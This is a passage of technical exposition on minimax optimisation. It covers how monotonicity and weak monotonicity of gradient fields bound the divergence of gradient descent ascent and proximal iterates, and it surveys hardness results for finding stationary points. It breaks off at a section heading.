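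The cancellation depends on the players having opposite interests. If both players minimise xy, each player's cost is linear in that player's own variable, but the field is now (y, x), and its Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). This matrix is symmetric with an eigenvalue of −1, so the field isn't monotone. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020) splits the cross-derivatives of any two-player game into a part that behaves like a shared objective and a part that behaves like a zero-sum game. Only the shared part enters the symmetric part of the Jacobian, and the shared part is zero in a minimax problem.

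The antisymmetric part still affects how points move. *A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2025) uses a linear approximation of the field to describe motion near an equilibrium. The symmetric part determines whether the distance to the equilibrium shrinks, and the antisymmetric part only adds rotation. The field of xy, for example, is pure rotation.

The amount of rotation can vary from place to place without affecting monotonicity. For f(x, y) = x² − y² + sin x sin y, the symmetric part is diagonal with entries 2 − sin x sin y and 2 + sin x sin y. Both are at least 1, so F is 1-strongly monotone, while the cross-derivative cos x cos y ranges from −1 to 1. *Learning Parametric Monotone Games* (2026) shows that the field of a monotone game with quadratic costs always splits into a monotone or strongly monotone symmetric part and a fixed rotation,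 and gives a non-quadratic monotone game that has no such global split.

The proximal penalty adds I/γ to the Jacobian, so for γ < 1/ρ the gradient field of the penalised problem is (1/γ − ρ)-strongly monotone. Liu and colleagues prove this without assuming that second derivatives exist.

### The quadratic example

The last function in the table is useful for separating the effects of curvature and interaction. Its field is

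F(x, y) = (−ρx + ay, −ax − ρy),

and its Jacobian has rows (−ρ, a) and (−a, −ρ) at every point. The terms with a cancel, which leaves

⟨F(z) − F(z'), z − z'⟩ = −ρ|z − z'|².

This is an equality, so the weak monotonicity modulus is exactly ρ for every a. The distance between two points moving along −F grows as e^(ρt), and a only sets how fast they rotate around each other.

Algorithms that take finite steps can still behave very differently as the interaction changes. Grimmer and colleagues run the proximal method on f(x, y) = h(x) + A·xy − g(y), where h and g are fixed polynomials and A is a number. For small A, four stationary points attract iterates that start nearby. For larger A, the iterates cycle, and for still larger A, they converge to a single stationary point from every start. The modulus of F is the same throughout, since A affects only the antisymmetric part of F's Jacobian.

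Negative comonotonicity, a different measure of nonmonotonicity, does depend on the interaction. It bounds the inner product below by −κ|F(z) − F(z')|², using the change in the field instead of the distance between the points. *Convergence of the Preconditioned Proximal Point Method and Douglas-Rachford Splitting* (2023) calculates the constant for a matrix of this form. For the quadratic example, κ = ρ/(ρ² + a²). With ρ = 0.1, κ falls from 10 at a = 0 to 0.099 at a = 1. This is why convergence on the quadratic example depends on a, even though ρ alone determines the weak monotonicity modulus.

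### Full monotonicity leaves no room for nonconvexity

If neither player's feasible set depends on the other's choice, a monotone gradient field makes f convex-concave, not mildly nonconvex. The modulus ρ can then be set to 0, so also assuming that f is weakly convex-weakly concave adds nothing. In the quadratic example, the field is not monotone for any ρ > 0, however strong the interaction between the players.

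The proof of this uses pairs of points that differ in only one player's variables, so it can fail if a constraint links the two players' variables. For example, let f(x, y) = −x²/2 − y² and suppose the constraint is x = y. The field is (−x, 2y), and between the points (s, s) and (t, t) the inner product is −(s − t)² + 2(s − t)² = (s − t)². The field is strongly monotone on this line, although f is concave in x.

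On a product of two sets, the assumptions that f is weakly convex-weakly concave and that F is monotone cover nonconvex problems only if "monotone" means weakly monotone. Weak monotonicity of F is equivalent to the condition already placed on f, so a convergence proof needs another assumption. Liu and colleagues, for example, also assume that the problem has a Minty solution, a point z\* with ⟨F(z), z − z\*⟩ ≥ 0 for every feasible z.

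The other two possibilities are substantive. Monotonicity may hold for the average loss over the data but not for individual examples, or the inequality may be required only at the points the algorithm visits.

### A monotone average of nonconvex examples

In machine learning, f is usually an average of losses f(x, y; s) over examples s. Its gradient field is the average of the fields for each example, so wrong-signed curvature in some examples can be offset by curvature in others.

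Let

f(x, y; s) = (s/2)x² + xy − (s/2)y²,

where s is 3 or −1 with equal chance. The field for one example is (sx + y, −x + sy), and its inner product is s|z − z'|². Examples with s = 3 have a 3-strongly monotone field. Examples with s = −1 are nonconvex-nonconcave. They are the quadratic example with ρ = 1 and a = 1. The average of s is 1, so the average loss is x²/2 + xy − y²/2 and its field is 1-strongly monotone.

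Stochastic gradient descent ascent (SGDA), which uses one random example per step, still takes half of its steps on nonconvex-nonconcave losses. Suppose two copies of SGDA start at different points and use the same example at each step. With step size η, one step multiplies their squared distance by (1 − ηs)² + η². For η = 0.1, this factor is 0.5 when s = 3 and 1.22 when s = −1, so the copies move apart on half of the steps. But their expected squared distance shrinks because the average factor is 0.86.

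The average loss can be convex-concave even if no single example's loss is. Let half the examples have loss x² + xy + y²/2 and the other half −x²/2 + xy − y². The first loss is convex rather than concave in y, and the second is concave rather than convex in x, but the average is x²/4 + xy − y²/4, whose gradient field is 1/2-strongly monotone.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues use a less tidy version, multiplying a fixed objective by a different random coefficient for each of 1,000 examples. The first 999 coefficients are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1, and the last is chosen to make the average exactly 1. A negative coefficient reverses the sign of the objective, so that example's field has a modulus as large as the coefficient's absolute value. The average field has a modulus between 0.001 and 0.1, depending on the setting.

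*Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives a generalisation bound (a bound on the gap between performance on training data and on unseen data) for smooth losses. It requires only the average loss over the training set to be convex-concave, whereas the paper's earlier bounds require the loss on every example to be convex-concave.

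The average is over the training set, so whether the assumption holds can depend on which examples were drawn. In the example with s = 3 or −1, if fewer than a quarter of the training examples have s = 3, the average of s is negative and the average field is only weakly monotone. The chance of this is about 5% for a training set of ten and less than one in a million for a training set of 100.

### Monotonicity only at the points the algorithm visits

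Lei and colleagues also weaken the condition in another way. Let z₁, z₂, … be the iterates of SGDA, and let F be the field of the average loss over the training set. They require only that, for each iterate zₜ, there is a number ρₜ ≥ 0 with

⟨F(zₜ) − F(z), zₜ − z⟩ ≥ −ρₜ|zₜ − z|² for every feasible z.

One of the two points is now always an iterate, and the modulus can change from step to step. If f is ρ-weakly convex-weakly concave, then ρₜ = ρ always works, but a much smaller value may be enough at some iterates.

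Take g(x) = x²/2 − 2cos x and f(x, y) = g(x) + xy − g(y). The second derivative of g is 1 + 2cos x, which ranges from −1 to 3, so the modulus of f is 1. The only stationary point is (0, 0), and it is a saddle point. The smallest ρₜ that works depends on the position of the iterate:

| Iterate | Smallest ρₜ |
|---|---|
| (π, π) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | about 0.07 |
| (0, 0) | 0 |

The modulus therefore shrinks as an algorithm moves from (π, π) towards the saddle point, although the function is nonconvex-nonconcave. Lei and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that ρₜ decreases similarly during training, because a nonconvex-nonconcave function can be approximately convex-concave around a saddle point.

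It would also be hard to confirm from a training run, because the inequality compares each iterate with every feasible point, including points far from the algorithm's path. At (1, 1) the function above has the right curvature for both players, since the second derivative of g there is about 2.1. But ρₜ = 0 fails, because the derivative of g is slightly lower near x = 4.2 than at x = 1. Measuring the curvature at the iterates therefore gives only a lower bound on ρₜ. A strongly negative eigenvalue of the symmetric part shows that ρₜ is large, but ρₜ can also be large without one.

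## Why does a monotone gradient field keep the iterates under control?

Run GDA twice on the same objective, with the same step size η but from two different starting points. Let z and v be the current points of the two runs, and let z' and v' be the points one step later. Subtracting one update from the other gives

z' − v' = (z − v) − η(F(z) − F(v)),

and squaring both sides gives

|z' − v'|² = |z − v|² − 2η⟨F(z) − F(v), z − v⟩ + η²|F(z) − F(v)|².

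The last term can only push the runs apart. If F is L-Lipschitz, it is at most L²η²|z − v|². The middle term is proportional to η instead of η², so it matters far more when steps are small, and its sign depends on F. If F is monotone, the inner product is never negative, so the middle term never increases the distance. Dropping it leaves

|z' − v'|² ≤ (1 + L²η²)|z − v|².

If F is μ-strongly monotone, the middle term is at most −2μη|z − v|², which pulls the runs together. If F is ρ-weakly monotone, the middle term can add up to 2ρη|z − v|². Any L-Lipschitz field is L-weakly monotone, so if nothing else is known about F, the middle term can add up to 2Lη|z − v|², and the factor becomes 1 + 2Lη + L²η² = (1 + Lη)².

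The table gives these factors for L = 1, η = 0.01 and a modulus μ or ρ of 0.01. The last column is the growth of the squared distance over 10,000 steps.

| Condition on F | Factor per step | Value | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ-strongly monotone | 1 − 2μη + L²η² | 0.9999 | 1/e, about 0.37 |
| monotone | 1 + L²η² | 1.0001 | e, about 2.7 |
| ρ-weakly monotone | 1 + 2ρη + L²η² | 1.0003 | e³, about 20 |
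| L-Lipschitz only | (1 + Lη)² | 1.0201 | e¹⁹⁹, about 3 × 10⁸⁶ |

*Train simultaneously, generalize better* proves the strongly monotone, monotone and Lipschitz bounds, and Lei and colleagues prove the weakly monotone one. The distance between the two runs grows by a factor of at most 1.6 if the field is monotone and at most 4.5 if it is 0.01-weakly monotone. With the Lipschitz bound alone, the runs would have to start within 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of each other to guarantee that they end within distance 1.

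The quadratic example attains these bounds, so they cannot be sharpened without a further assumption. Its field satisfies |F(z) − F(v)| = L|z − v|, with L² = ρ² + a², and the inner product of F(z) − F(v) with z − v is −ρ|z − v|². One GDA step therefore multiplies the squared distance between z and v by exactly 1 + 2ρη + L²η². Setting ρ = 0 gives the monotone factor 1 + L²η², and setting a = 0 gives ρ = L and the factor (1 + Lη)².

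The bounds also hold when the players are constrained to convex sets. GDA then moves each new point to the nearest feasible point, and this projection never increases the distance between two points.

Strong monotonicity brings the runs together only if the step size η is below 2μ/L², because L²η² outweighs 2μη above that value. The best step size is μ/L², which multiplies the squared distance between the runs by 1 − μ²/L² at each step. For f = x²/4 + xy − y²/4, where μ = 1/2 and L² = 1.25, the step size must be below 0.8, and the best step size, 0.4, multiplies the squared distance by 0.8.

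### How large the steps can be

For any s, 1 + s ≤ eˢ. Multiplying the weakly monotone factors for step sizes η₁, η₂, … therefore shows that the squared distance grows by at most

exp(2ρ·Ση + L²·Ση²),

where the sums run over all steps. In the weakly monotone row of the table, the first part of the exponent is 2 and the second is 1, which gives e³. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps leaves the first part at 2 but reduces the second to 0.5. Smaller steps thus remove the growth caused by moving in finite jumps. They don't remove the growth caused by wrong-signed curvature, which also separates points that move continuously along −F.

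A run can travel no further than the sum of its step sizes, Ση, times the largest value of |F| along its path. For a monotone field, only Ση² has to stay bounded for runs to stay close to each other. With a constant step size of 1/(L√T) over T steps, L²Ση² equals 1 while Ση = √T/L, so the runs can travel arbitrarily far as T grows and still stay close. For a ρ-weakly monotone field, ρΣη must stay bounded too. If ρ = 0.01, keeping 2ρΣη below 1 means keeping Ση below 50, however many steps there are.

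Decreasing step sizes illustrate this trade-off. With ηₜ = 1/t, L = 1 and ρ = 0.01, the squared distance grows by a factor of at most 4.5 over 10,000 steps. The Lipschitz bound for the same schedule is the product of (1 + 1/t)², which is 10,001², or about 10⁸. But the step sizes sum to only 9.8, compared with 100 for a constant step size of 0.01.

The limit on the sum of the step sizes loosens if the modulus falls during the run. If the inequality holds at the iterates with a modulus ρₜ that changes from step to step, each factor becomes 1 + 2ρₜηₜ + L²ηₜ², so the sums of ρₜηₜ and ηₜ² have to stay bounded. Lei and colleagues calculate that if ρₜ falls like t^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, both sums stay bounded when the step sizes are proportional to the smaller of t^(α − 1) and t^(−1/2), divided by log T. For α = 1/2, the sum of the step sizes then grows like √T/log T instead of staying constant.

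For SGDA, suppose the two runs use the same random example at each step. The middle term is linear in the field, so its expected value depends only on the average field, while the squared term depends on the field of each example. In the earlier example with s = 3 or −1 and η = 0.1, the middle term contributes −0.2 and the squared term 0.06, which gives the average factor of 0.86. If every example's field is L-Lipschitz, the factors in the table hold on average, with the modulus of the average field. The same expansion is the core of the generalisation argument by Lei and colleagues, which compares two runs whose training sets differ in one example.

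### Objectives with kinks

If f has kinks, F jumps and no L exists. Suppose instead that the gradients in x and in y each have size at most G. Then |F| is at most √2·G, two values of F differ by at most 2√2·G, and the squared term is at most 8G²η². For a monotone field,

|z' − v'|² ≤ |z − v|² + 8G²η².

The growth is now additive, so each step can add a fixed amount even if the runs are almost at the same point. For f(x, y) = |x| − |y|, the field is (sign of x, sign of y). Suppose the runs start at (ε, ε) and (−ε, −ε) for a tiny ε. One GDA step moves each run past the kink to the other side, and their squared distance goes from 8ε² to 8(η − ε)², almost the 8η² that the bound allows for G = 1. The next step returns both runs to their starting points, so the growth doesn't accumulate here.

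With G = 1, η = 0.01 and a monotone gradient field, 10,000 steps add at most 8 to the squared distance between two runs, so runs that start almost together end at most about 2.8 apart. Without monotonicity, the gap can grow by 2√2·Gη at every step, reaching 283 after 10,000 steps. It grows this fast for the function −|x| + |y|. GDA steps on this function lead away from the kinks, so runs that start at (ε, ε) and (−ε, −ε) keep moving in opposite directions. The function isn't weakly convex-weakly concave for any ρ.

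For a ρ-weakly monotone field, Lei and colleagues obtain both kinds of growth:

|z' − v'|² ≤ (1 + 2ρη)|z − v|² + 8G²η².

With ρ = 0.01 and the other values as before, the squared distance between two runs after 10,000 steps is at most 7.4 times its initial value plus 26. Runs that start almost together therefore end at most 5.1 apart.

When the objective has kinks, strong monotonicity does not guarantee that the runs converge to each other under a constant step size. Each step shrinks the squared distance between them by a factor of 1 − 2μη but can add up to 8G²η², and the two effects balance at a squared distance of 4G²η/μ. With the decreasing step size ηₜ = 1/(μt), the bound on the squared distance falls in proportion to 1/t.

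To keep the runs close under plain monotonicity, Ση² has to be small, not just bounded. With a constant step size of T^(−3/4), which Lei and colleagues use for nonsmooth problems, Ση² is 1/√T. For T = 10,000, the step size is 0.001, and runs that start almost together end at most 0.28 apart.

### The proximal step

Now let two runs of the proximal method go from w and v to w' and v'. Since w = w' + γF(w') and v = v' + γF(v'), subtracting and squaring gives

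|w − v|² = |w' − v'|² + 2γ⟨F(w') − F(v'), w' − v'⟩ + γ²|F(w') − F(v')|².

The new distance is now on the right-hand side, so the squared term, which pushes GDA runs apart, brings proximal runs together. If F is monotone, neither of the last two terms is negative, and therefore

|w' − v'| ≤ |w − v|.

A map with this property is nonexpansive. The proximal step is nonexpansive for every step size γ > 0, with no smoothness assumption. In the setting of the table, two proximal runs end no further apart than they started.

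For a ρ-weakly monotone field, multiply w − v = w' − v' + γ(F(w') − F(v')) by w' − v' instead of squaring it:

⟨w − v, w' − v'⟩ = |w' − v'|² + γ⟨F(w') − F(v'), w' − v'⟩ ≥ (1 − γρ)|w' − v'|².

The left-hand side is at most |w − v||w' − v'|. If γρ < 1, dividing by (1 − γρ)|w' − v'| gives

|w' − v'| ≤ |w − v|/(1 − γρ).

The proximal step is therefore Lipschitz with constant 1/(1 − γρ). The same calculation for a μ-strongly monotone field gives 1/(1 + μγ), so the step brings the runs closer together for every value of γ. *Train simultaneously, generalize better* proves the weaker bound 1/(1 − γL) for smooth objectives without using a separate modulus ρ.

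With ρ = 0.01 and γ = 0.01, 10,000 proximal steps multiply the squared distance by at most e², compared with e³ for GDA. The extra factor of e for GDA comes from the squared term. Taking 100 proximal steps with γ = 1 gives almost the same bound, about 7.5, because for small γρ the growth depends almost entirely on the sum of γρ over all steps.

The constant 1/(1 − γρ) is a worst case, since it ignores the interaction between the players. In the quadratic example, a proximal step multiplies the distance between two runs by exactly

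1/√((1 − γρ)² + γ²a²).

Without interaction (a = 0), the factor equals the bound. With ρ = 0.01, a = 1 and γ = 1, the bound allows the distance to grow by 1% per step, but the distance is actually multiplied by 0.71. For GDA, the factor is 1 + 2ρη + (ρ² + a²)η², which instead increases with a.

### Solving for the proximal point

The proximal point w' solves G(u) = 0, where

G(u) = F(u) + (u − w)/γ.

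G is (1/γ − ρ)-strongly monotone whenever γ < 1/ρ, even if F isn't monotone. The equation G = 0 can't have two different solutions u and v, because ⟨G(u) − G(v), u − v⟩ would then be zero, and strong monotonicity requires it to be positive. Liu and colleagues note that strong monotonicity also guarantees that a solution exists, including on a closed convex feasible set.

Strong monotonicity also gives a way to compute the solution. GDA on the subproblem, with step size s, is

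u' = u − s(F(u) + (u − w)/γ).

If s = γ, this reduces to u' = w − γF(u), the repeated guess from the first section, whose convergence proof needs γL < 1. Smaller values of s make it converge for every γ below 1/ρ. The Lipschitz constant of G is at most L + 1/γ, so the best step size from the strongly monotone bound gives a factor of at most

1 − ((1 − γρ)/(1 + γL))²

for the squared distance to the proximal point. With L = 1 and ρ = 0.01, choosing γ = 1 gives 0.755, and three GDA steps are enough to halve the squared distance. With γ = 50, the factor is about 0.9999 and halving takes about 7,200 steps. A larger γ lets each proximal step go further but makes it more expensive to compute.

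### The distance moved as a measure of stationarity

Without constraints, the equation for the proximal step gives |F(w')| = |w − w'|/γ. Liu and colleagues extend this to constrained problems. The proximal point then satisfies

⟨F(w') + (w' − w)/γ, z − w'⟩ ≥ 0 for every feasible z,

and moving the second part to the other side gives

⟨F(w'), z − w'⟩ ≥ −(|w − w'|/γ)|z − w'|.

At an exact stationary point, the right-hand side would be zero. The stationarity condition at w' therefore fails by at most |w − w'|/γ per unit of distance, which bounds the stationarity residual. For example, suppose a single player minimises x on the interval from 0 to 1, with γ = 0.5. The field is 1 everywhere, so its size doesn't measure progress. From x = 0.3, the proximal step lands on the minimiser 0 and the bound is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. From x = 0, the step stays at 0 and the bound is 0.

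The residual bound can also be estimated before computing the proximal point. Grimmer and colleagues show that if a field is μ-strongly monotone, the distance from any point to its zero is at most the size of the field there divided by μ. Apply this to G at the point w, where G(w) = F(w):

|w − w'|/γ ≤ |F(w)|/(1 − γρ).

So a small field at w guarantees a short proximal step. The converse fails at kinks, where the field can be large close to a saddle point. Grimmer and colleagues prove that |w − w'|/γ equals the size of the saddle envelope's gradient at w, as with the Moreau envelope in minimisation.

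Nonexpansiveness has a useful consequence here. Let w₀, w₁, w₂, … be a single run of the proximal method, and treat the same run started one step later as a second run. If F is monotone, the distance between them never grows, which means

|wₖ₊₁ − wₖ₊₂| ≤ |wₖ − wₖ₊₁|.

When the gradient field is monotone, the steps never get longer, so the residual bound never rises. Under ρ-weak monotonicity, the bound can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γρ) at each step.

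### Staying together without approaching a solution

Two runs can stay close to each other while both move away from every solution. On f = xy with η = 0.01, 10,000 GDA steps multiply the distance between two runs by only 1.65, and each run's distance from the saddle point grows by the same factor. In *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, Farnia and Ozdaglar ran SGDA on a 50-dimensional problem of this type with a step size of 0.02, and capped the norm of each player's variables at 100. Growth by √(1 + η²) per step compounds to twentyfold over 15,000 steps, and the variables reached the cap at about that point.

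A monotone problem may also have no solution for the iterates to approach. The function f(x, y) = x, without constraints, has the constant field (1, 0), which is monotone. Each GDA or proximal step moves all points by the same vector, so the distance between two runs never changes, and the residual stays at 1.

If a stationary point z\* exists and there are no constraints, then F(z\*) = 0, and a run that starts at z\* stays there. Every bound on the distance between two runs is then also a bound on one run's distance to z\*. For GDA on a monotone field, that only limits how fast the run can move away. For the proximal step, the expansion from the first section can be rearranged to

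|w' − z\*|² = |w − z\*|² − 2γ⟨F(w'), w' − z\*⟩ − |w − w'|².

If the inner product is never negative, every step reduces the squared distance to z\* by at least the squared length of the step, so the squared lengths of T steps sum to at most |w₀ − z\*|². For a monotone field the last step is the shortest, so its length is at most |w₀ − z\*|/√T, and the residual (the size of the field) is at most |w₀ − z\*|/(γ√T). On xy with γ = 0.5 and a start at distance 1, the bound after 20 steps is 0.45, and the actual residual is 0.11.

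This argument uses ⟨F(w'), w' − z\*⟩ ≥ 0, which compares the iterate with one solution instead of comparing every pair of points. That inequality can hold for a field that isn't monotone. Take again g(x) = x²/2 − 2cos x and f(x, y) = g(x) + xy − g(y), whose only stationary point is (0, 0). The interaction terms cancel, leaving

⟨F(z), z⟩ = x(x + 2sin x) + y(y + 2sin y) ≥ 0.56|z|².

The last step holds because sin x/x never falls below −0.218. The field is Lipschitz with L = 2 + √2, so a GDA step with η = 0.05 multiplies the squared distance to the saddle point (0, 0) by at most 1 − 0.056 + 0.029, or about 0.973, and every run converges there. But if two runs start close together near (π, π), the distance between them grows by about 5% on the first step, because both players' curvature has the wrong sign there.

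Two runs can even converge to different points. For f(x, y) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − y²/2, GDA with a small step size converges to the saddle point (1, 0) from (0.001, 0) and to the saddle point (−1, 0) from (−0.001, 0), so the distance between the runs grows from 0.002 towards 2.

Strong monotonicity keeps runs together and also brings them to a solution. It only has to hold in a region around the starting point z₀. Grimmer and colleagues prove that if f is smooth and μ-strongly convex-strongly concave for x and y within distance 2|F(z₀)|/μ of their starting values, GDA with a step size below 2μ/L² converges to a stationary point in that region.

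Weak monotonicity gives no such guarantee, even if γ is small enough for every proximal step to have a unique solution. In the quadratic example with a = 0, the proximal step is w' = w/(1 − γρ), so each step multiplies the distance from the only stationary point, (0, 0), by 1/(1 − γρ). With ρ = 0.01 and γ = 1, both this distance and the step length grow by about 1% per step.

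## Are weak convexity and weak concavity enough to find a stationary point?

Weak convexity and weak concavity are not enough. As shown earlier, every L-smooth function is weakly convex-weakly concave with ρ = L, so the two conditions exclude no smooth objective unless something limits ρ. A method that was fast on every weakly convex-weakly concave f would therefore be fast on every smooth nonconvex-nonconcave problem, but these problems are hard in the worst case.

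The second premise is much harder to prove than the first. For problems where each player has a separate feasible set, the proof dates only from February 2026.

### A stationary point exists, but where?

Let X and Y be closed, bounded and convex, and let f be smooth. A point z is ε-stationary if

⟨F(z), z' − z⟩ ≥ −ε|z' − z| for every feasible z'.

To first order, no feasible move then gains the players more than ε per unit of distance.

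ε-stationary points always exist, even for ε = 0. Taking a GDA step and then moving to the nearest feasible point is a continuous map from the feasible set to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some point in place. That point is stationary, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it.

Trying every point on a grid works when there are very few variables. Suppose x and y are single numbers between 0 and 1, L = 1 and ε = 0.01. A grid of about 5,000 points is certain to contain an ε-stationary point, because F changes little between a stationary point and its nearest grid point. With ten variables per player, the grid needs about 10⁴⁷ points by the same argument. A practical method has to avoid this growth with the dimension.

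The hardness papers below use a slightly different measure of stationarity, the total first-order gain from a feasible move. On the cube [0, 1]^d × [0, 1]^d, no move is longer than √(2d), so an ε-stationary point has a total gain of at most ε√(2d). Their results therefore carry over, with ε smaller by a factor of √(2d).

### Two problems that stay tractable

In minimisation, the number of steps needn't grow with the dimension. Gradient descent finds an ε-stationary point in at most 2LΔ/ε² steps, where Δ is the function's starting value minus its lowest value. With L = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 20,000 steps, whether there are ten variables or a billion.

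Now suppose that f is nonconvex in x but concave in y. For each x, a method can efficiently compute the maximiser's best reply, which leaves the minimisation of

Φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y).

This function can have kinks, but it is L-weakly convex, since Φ(x) + (L/2)|x|² is a maximum of convex functions. Its Moreau envelope can therefore serve as the quantity that decreases. *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) proves that reaching an envelope gradient of size ε takes on the order of L²RΔ/ε³ gradient evaluations in the worst case, where R is the diameter of Y and Δ is the starting gap of Φ. The bound covers deterministic methods that leave each coordinate at zero until some gradient has a nonzero entry there. Existing methods match it up to a logarithmic factor. With noisy gradients, the order rises to 1/ε⁶, which is still polynomial.

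Weak convexity in x is enough here because f is concave in y. If f is nonconcave in y, computing Φ(x) requires solving a nonconvex problem globally, so this approach no longer works.

### Long paths and the class PPAD

Suppose f takes values between −1 and 1, and a single player moves downhill along a path whose slope is always at least ε. The path can't be longer than 2/ε, because every unit of length lowers f by at least ε. With two opposing players, one player's increases in f can offset the other's decreases, so a path of improving moves can wind through the cube for an exponentially long distance while f stays between −1 and 1. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that the function values may then give very little information about how far along the path a point lies.

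The complexity class PPAD captures searches of this kind. Its defining problem, End-of-a-Line, concerns a directed graph with 2ⁿ nodes, each with at most one incoming and one outgoing edge, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. The graph is too large to write down, but two short programs describe it, one computing the next node and the other the previous node. Given one end of a line, the task is to find any other end of a line. Another end must exist because every line has two ends. Following the line will reach it, but this can take about 10³⁰ steps for n = 100.

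A problem is in PPAD if a polynomial-time translation turns it into End-of-a-Line, PPAD-hard if one turns End-of-a-Line into it, and PPAD-complete if both exist. Finding an approximate fixed point of a Brouwer map and finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with general payoffs are both PPAD-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for the whole class. Complexity theorists think such an algorithm is unlikely to exist, but nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

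A query lower bound needs no such assumption. It applies to algorithms that have no formula for f and can only query its value and gradient at points they choose. The bound is on the number of queries, with unlimited computation allowed between them. However, it does not cover algorithms that exploit a written description of f.

### The earlier result, for joint constraints

In a 2020 preprint, published in 2021, Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-complete when linear constraints may link x and y. They also proved that any algorithm for this problem needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of 1/ε, L, the dimension or the Lipschitz constant of f.

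This result depends heavily on the constraints. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) showed that the problem stays PPAD-hard under joint constraints even if f is quadratic in x and linear in y. Such an f is concave in y, so the problem would be tractable with separate constraints. The question was therefore open for separate feasible sets, also the setting where weak convexity-concavity and weak monotonicity are equivalent.

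### Why separate constraints were difficult

A convenient source of hard problems is the variational inequality. Given a field G on the cube [0, 1]^m, find a point z with ⟨G(z), z' − z⟩ ≥ 0 for every z' in the cube. This is PPAD-hard even for G(z) = Bz + c, with B a matrix and c a vector. To turn it into a minimax problem, let

f(x, y) = ⟨G(x), x − y⟩.

If J is the Jacobian of G, the joint gradient field of f is

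(G(x) + J(x)ᵀ(x − y), G(x)).

When x = y, the extra term is zero and both components equal G(x), so a stationary point with x = y solves the variational inequality. A joint constraint that keeps x close to y makes the extra term negligible.

With separate constraints, f would have to keep x and y close together, which it can't do. Adding −|x − y|² to f rewards the maximiser for staying close to x, but rewards the minimiser equally for moving away from y.

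Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead let the players separate and use the distance between them to encode values. They start from the PPAD-complete problem of finding values consistent with every gate of a circuit with feedback loops. Each node of the circuit gets a block of x-variables and a block of y-variables. A large distance between the two blocks stands for 1 and a small distance for 0.

The signal at a node affects the gates it feeds, so the players could gain by distorting it. To cancel this incentive, the construction gives each node n copies of its variables and adds Mᵢ|xᵢ − yᵢ|² to f for the i-th copy, with the weights Mᵢ spread evenly over positive and negative values. The term that creates the incentive grows only like log n, while the range of the weights grows like n, so in some of the copies the weight almost cancels the term.

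The construction must still push x and y apart wherever a gate should output 1. By Brouwer's theorem, any smooth term that vanishes at x = y has a stationary point with x = y, so the construction can't remove these points. It makes them hard to find by building the push out of a linear variational inequality. If x and y stay close where they should separate, one of the copies solves that inequality. Every approximate stationary point therefore yields either a consistent circuit or a solution of the variational inequality, and finding either is PPAD-hard.

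The resulting theorem covers f on [0, 1]^d × [0, 1]^d, with no constraint linking the players' variables. Finding an ε-stationary point is PPAD-hard even if 1/ε, L, the Lipschitz constant and the range of f all grow only polynomially with d. So unless PPAD = P, no algorithm can find such a point for every smooth f in time polynomial in d, L and 1/ε.

### Exponentially many queries

This proof gives no query lower bound, because the circuit contains nothing hidden. An algorithm with unlimited computing time could solve it without any queries. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) proves a query lower bound by adding a gate that computes a hidden function, which an algorithm can learn only by querying, and by replacing the linear variational inequality with a hidden Brouwer map.

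The theorem covers functions f on the same cube with values between −1 and 1, where f and its gradient are both 1-Lipschitz. If ε is a small enough inverse polynomial in d, any algorithm that finds an ε-stationary point needs at least 2^(d^c) queries in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. Querying derivatives up to any fixed order doesn't help.

These functions are 1-smooth, so they are weakly convex-weakly concave with ρ = 1. Hence, without any assumption about PPAD, no method can find a stationary point of every 1-weakly convex-weakly concave function with a number of queries polynomial in d and 1/ε.

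The exponential bound is weak at realistic sizes, however. The sizes in the construction give c = 1/36, and for a billion variables d^(1/36) is only about 1.8. The theorem describes the limit of large d, so it gives no useful estimate of the work required for a network of any realistic size. The true worst case could be far harder than this proof shows, and a particular learning problem could be far easier than the worst case.

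### Constant curvature doesn't help

Two independent papers from June 2026 show that finding a stationary point on the cube is PPAD-hard even for quadratic polynomials, which are simpler than the hard functions described so far.

Without constraints, finding a stationary point of a quadratic f is easy, since F is linear and F(z) = 0 is a system of linear equations. On a cube, each variable can sit at its lower end, at its upper end or in between. Once we fix this pattern for all the variables, finding a stationary point with that pattern is a linear program. But two players with 50 variables each have 3¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and the hard part is finding one that has a stationary point.

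Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, prove this for an inverse-polynomial ε, even if f has no squared terms and each variable appears in at most three terms. Such a function is linear in each variable separately, but it need not be jointly convex in one player's variables because it can contain products such as x₁x₂.

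The sparsity also limits ρ. With coefficients between −1 and 1, each row of the Hessian has at most three nonzero entries, each at most 1 in absolute value, so every eigenvalue is at most 3 in absolute value. The problem is PPAD-hard even though ρ and L are at most 3 for any number of variables and the curvature is the same at every point.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, reach the same conclusion for quadratics and apply it to games between teams whose members choose their strategies independently. If two teammates play an action with probabilities p and q, their payoff can contain the product pq, which is neither convex nor concave in (p, q). Finding an equilibrium takes polynomial time with one player per team but is PPAD-complete with two players per team.

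Both papers first build a hard cubic polynomial and then remove the cubic terms. For a variable t between 0 and 1, t³ is almost equal to the largest of its tangent lines at a fine grid of points. Anagnostides and colleagues add auxiliary variables that select the largest tangent line. The product of a selecting variable and a tangent line is quadratic, so the new polynomial has degree 2, and its slopes are nearly the same as those of the cubic polynomial.

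### One variable per player

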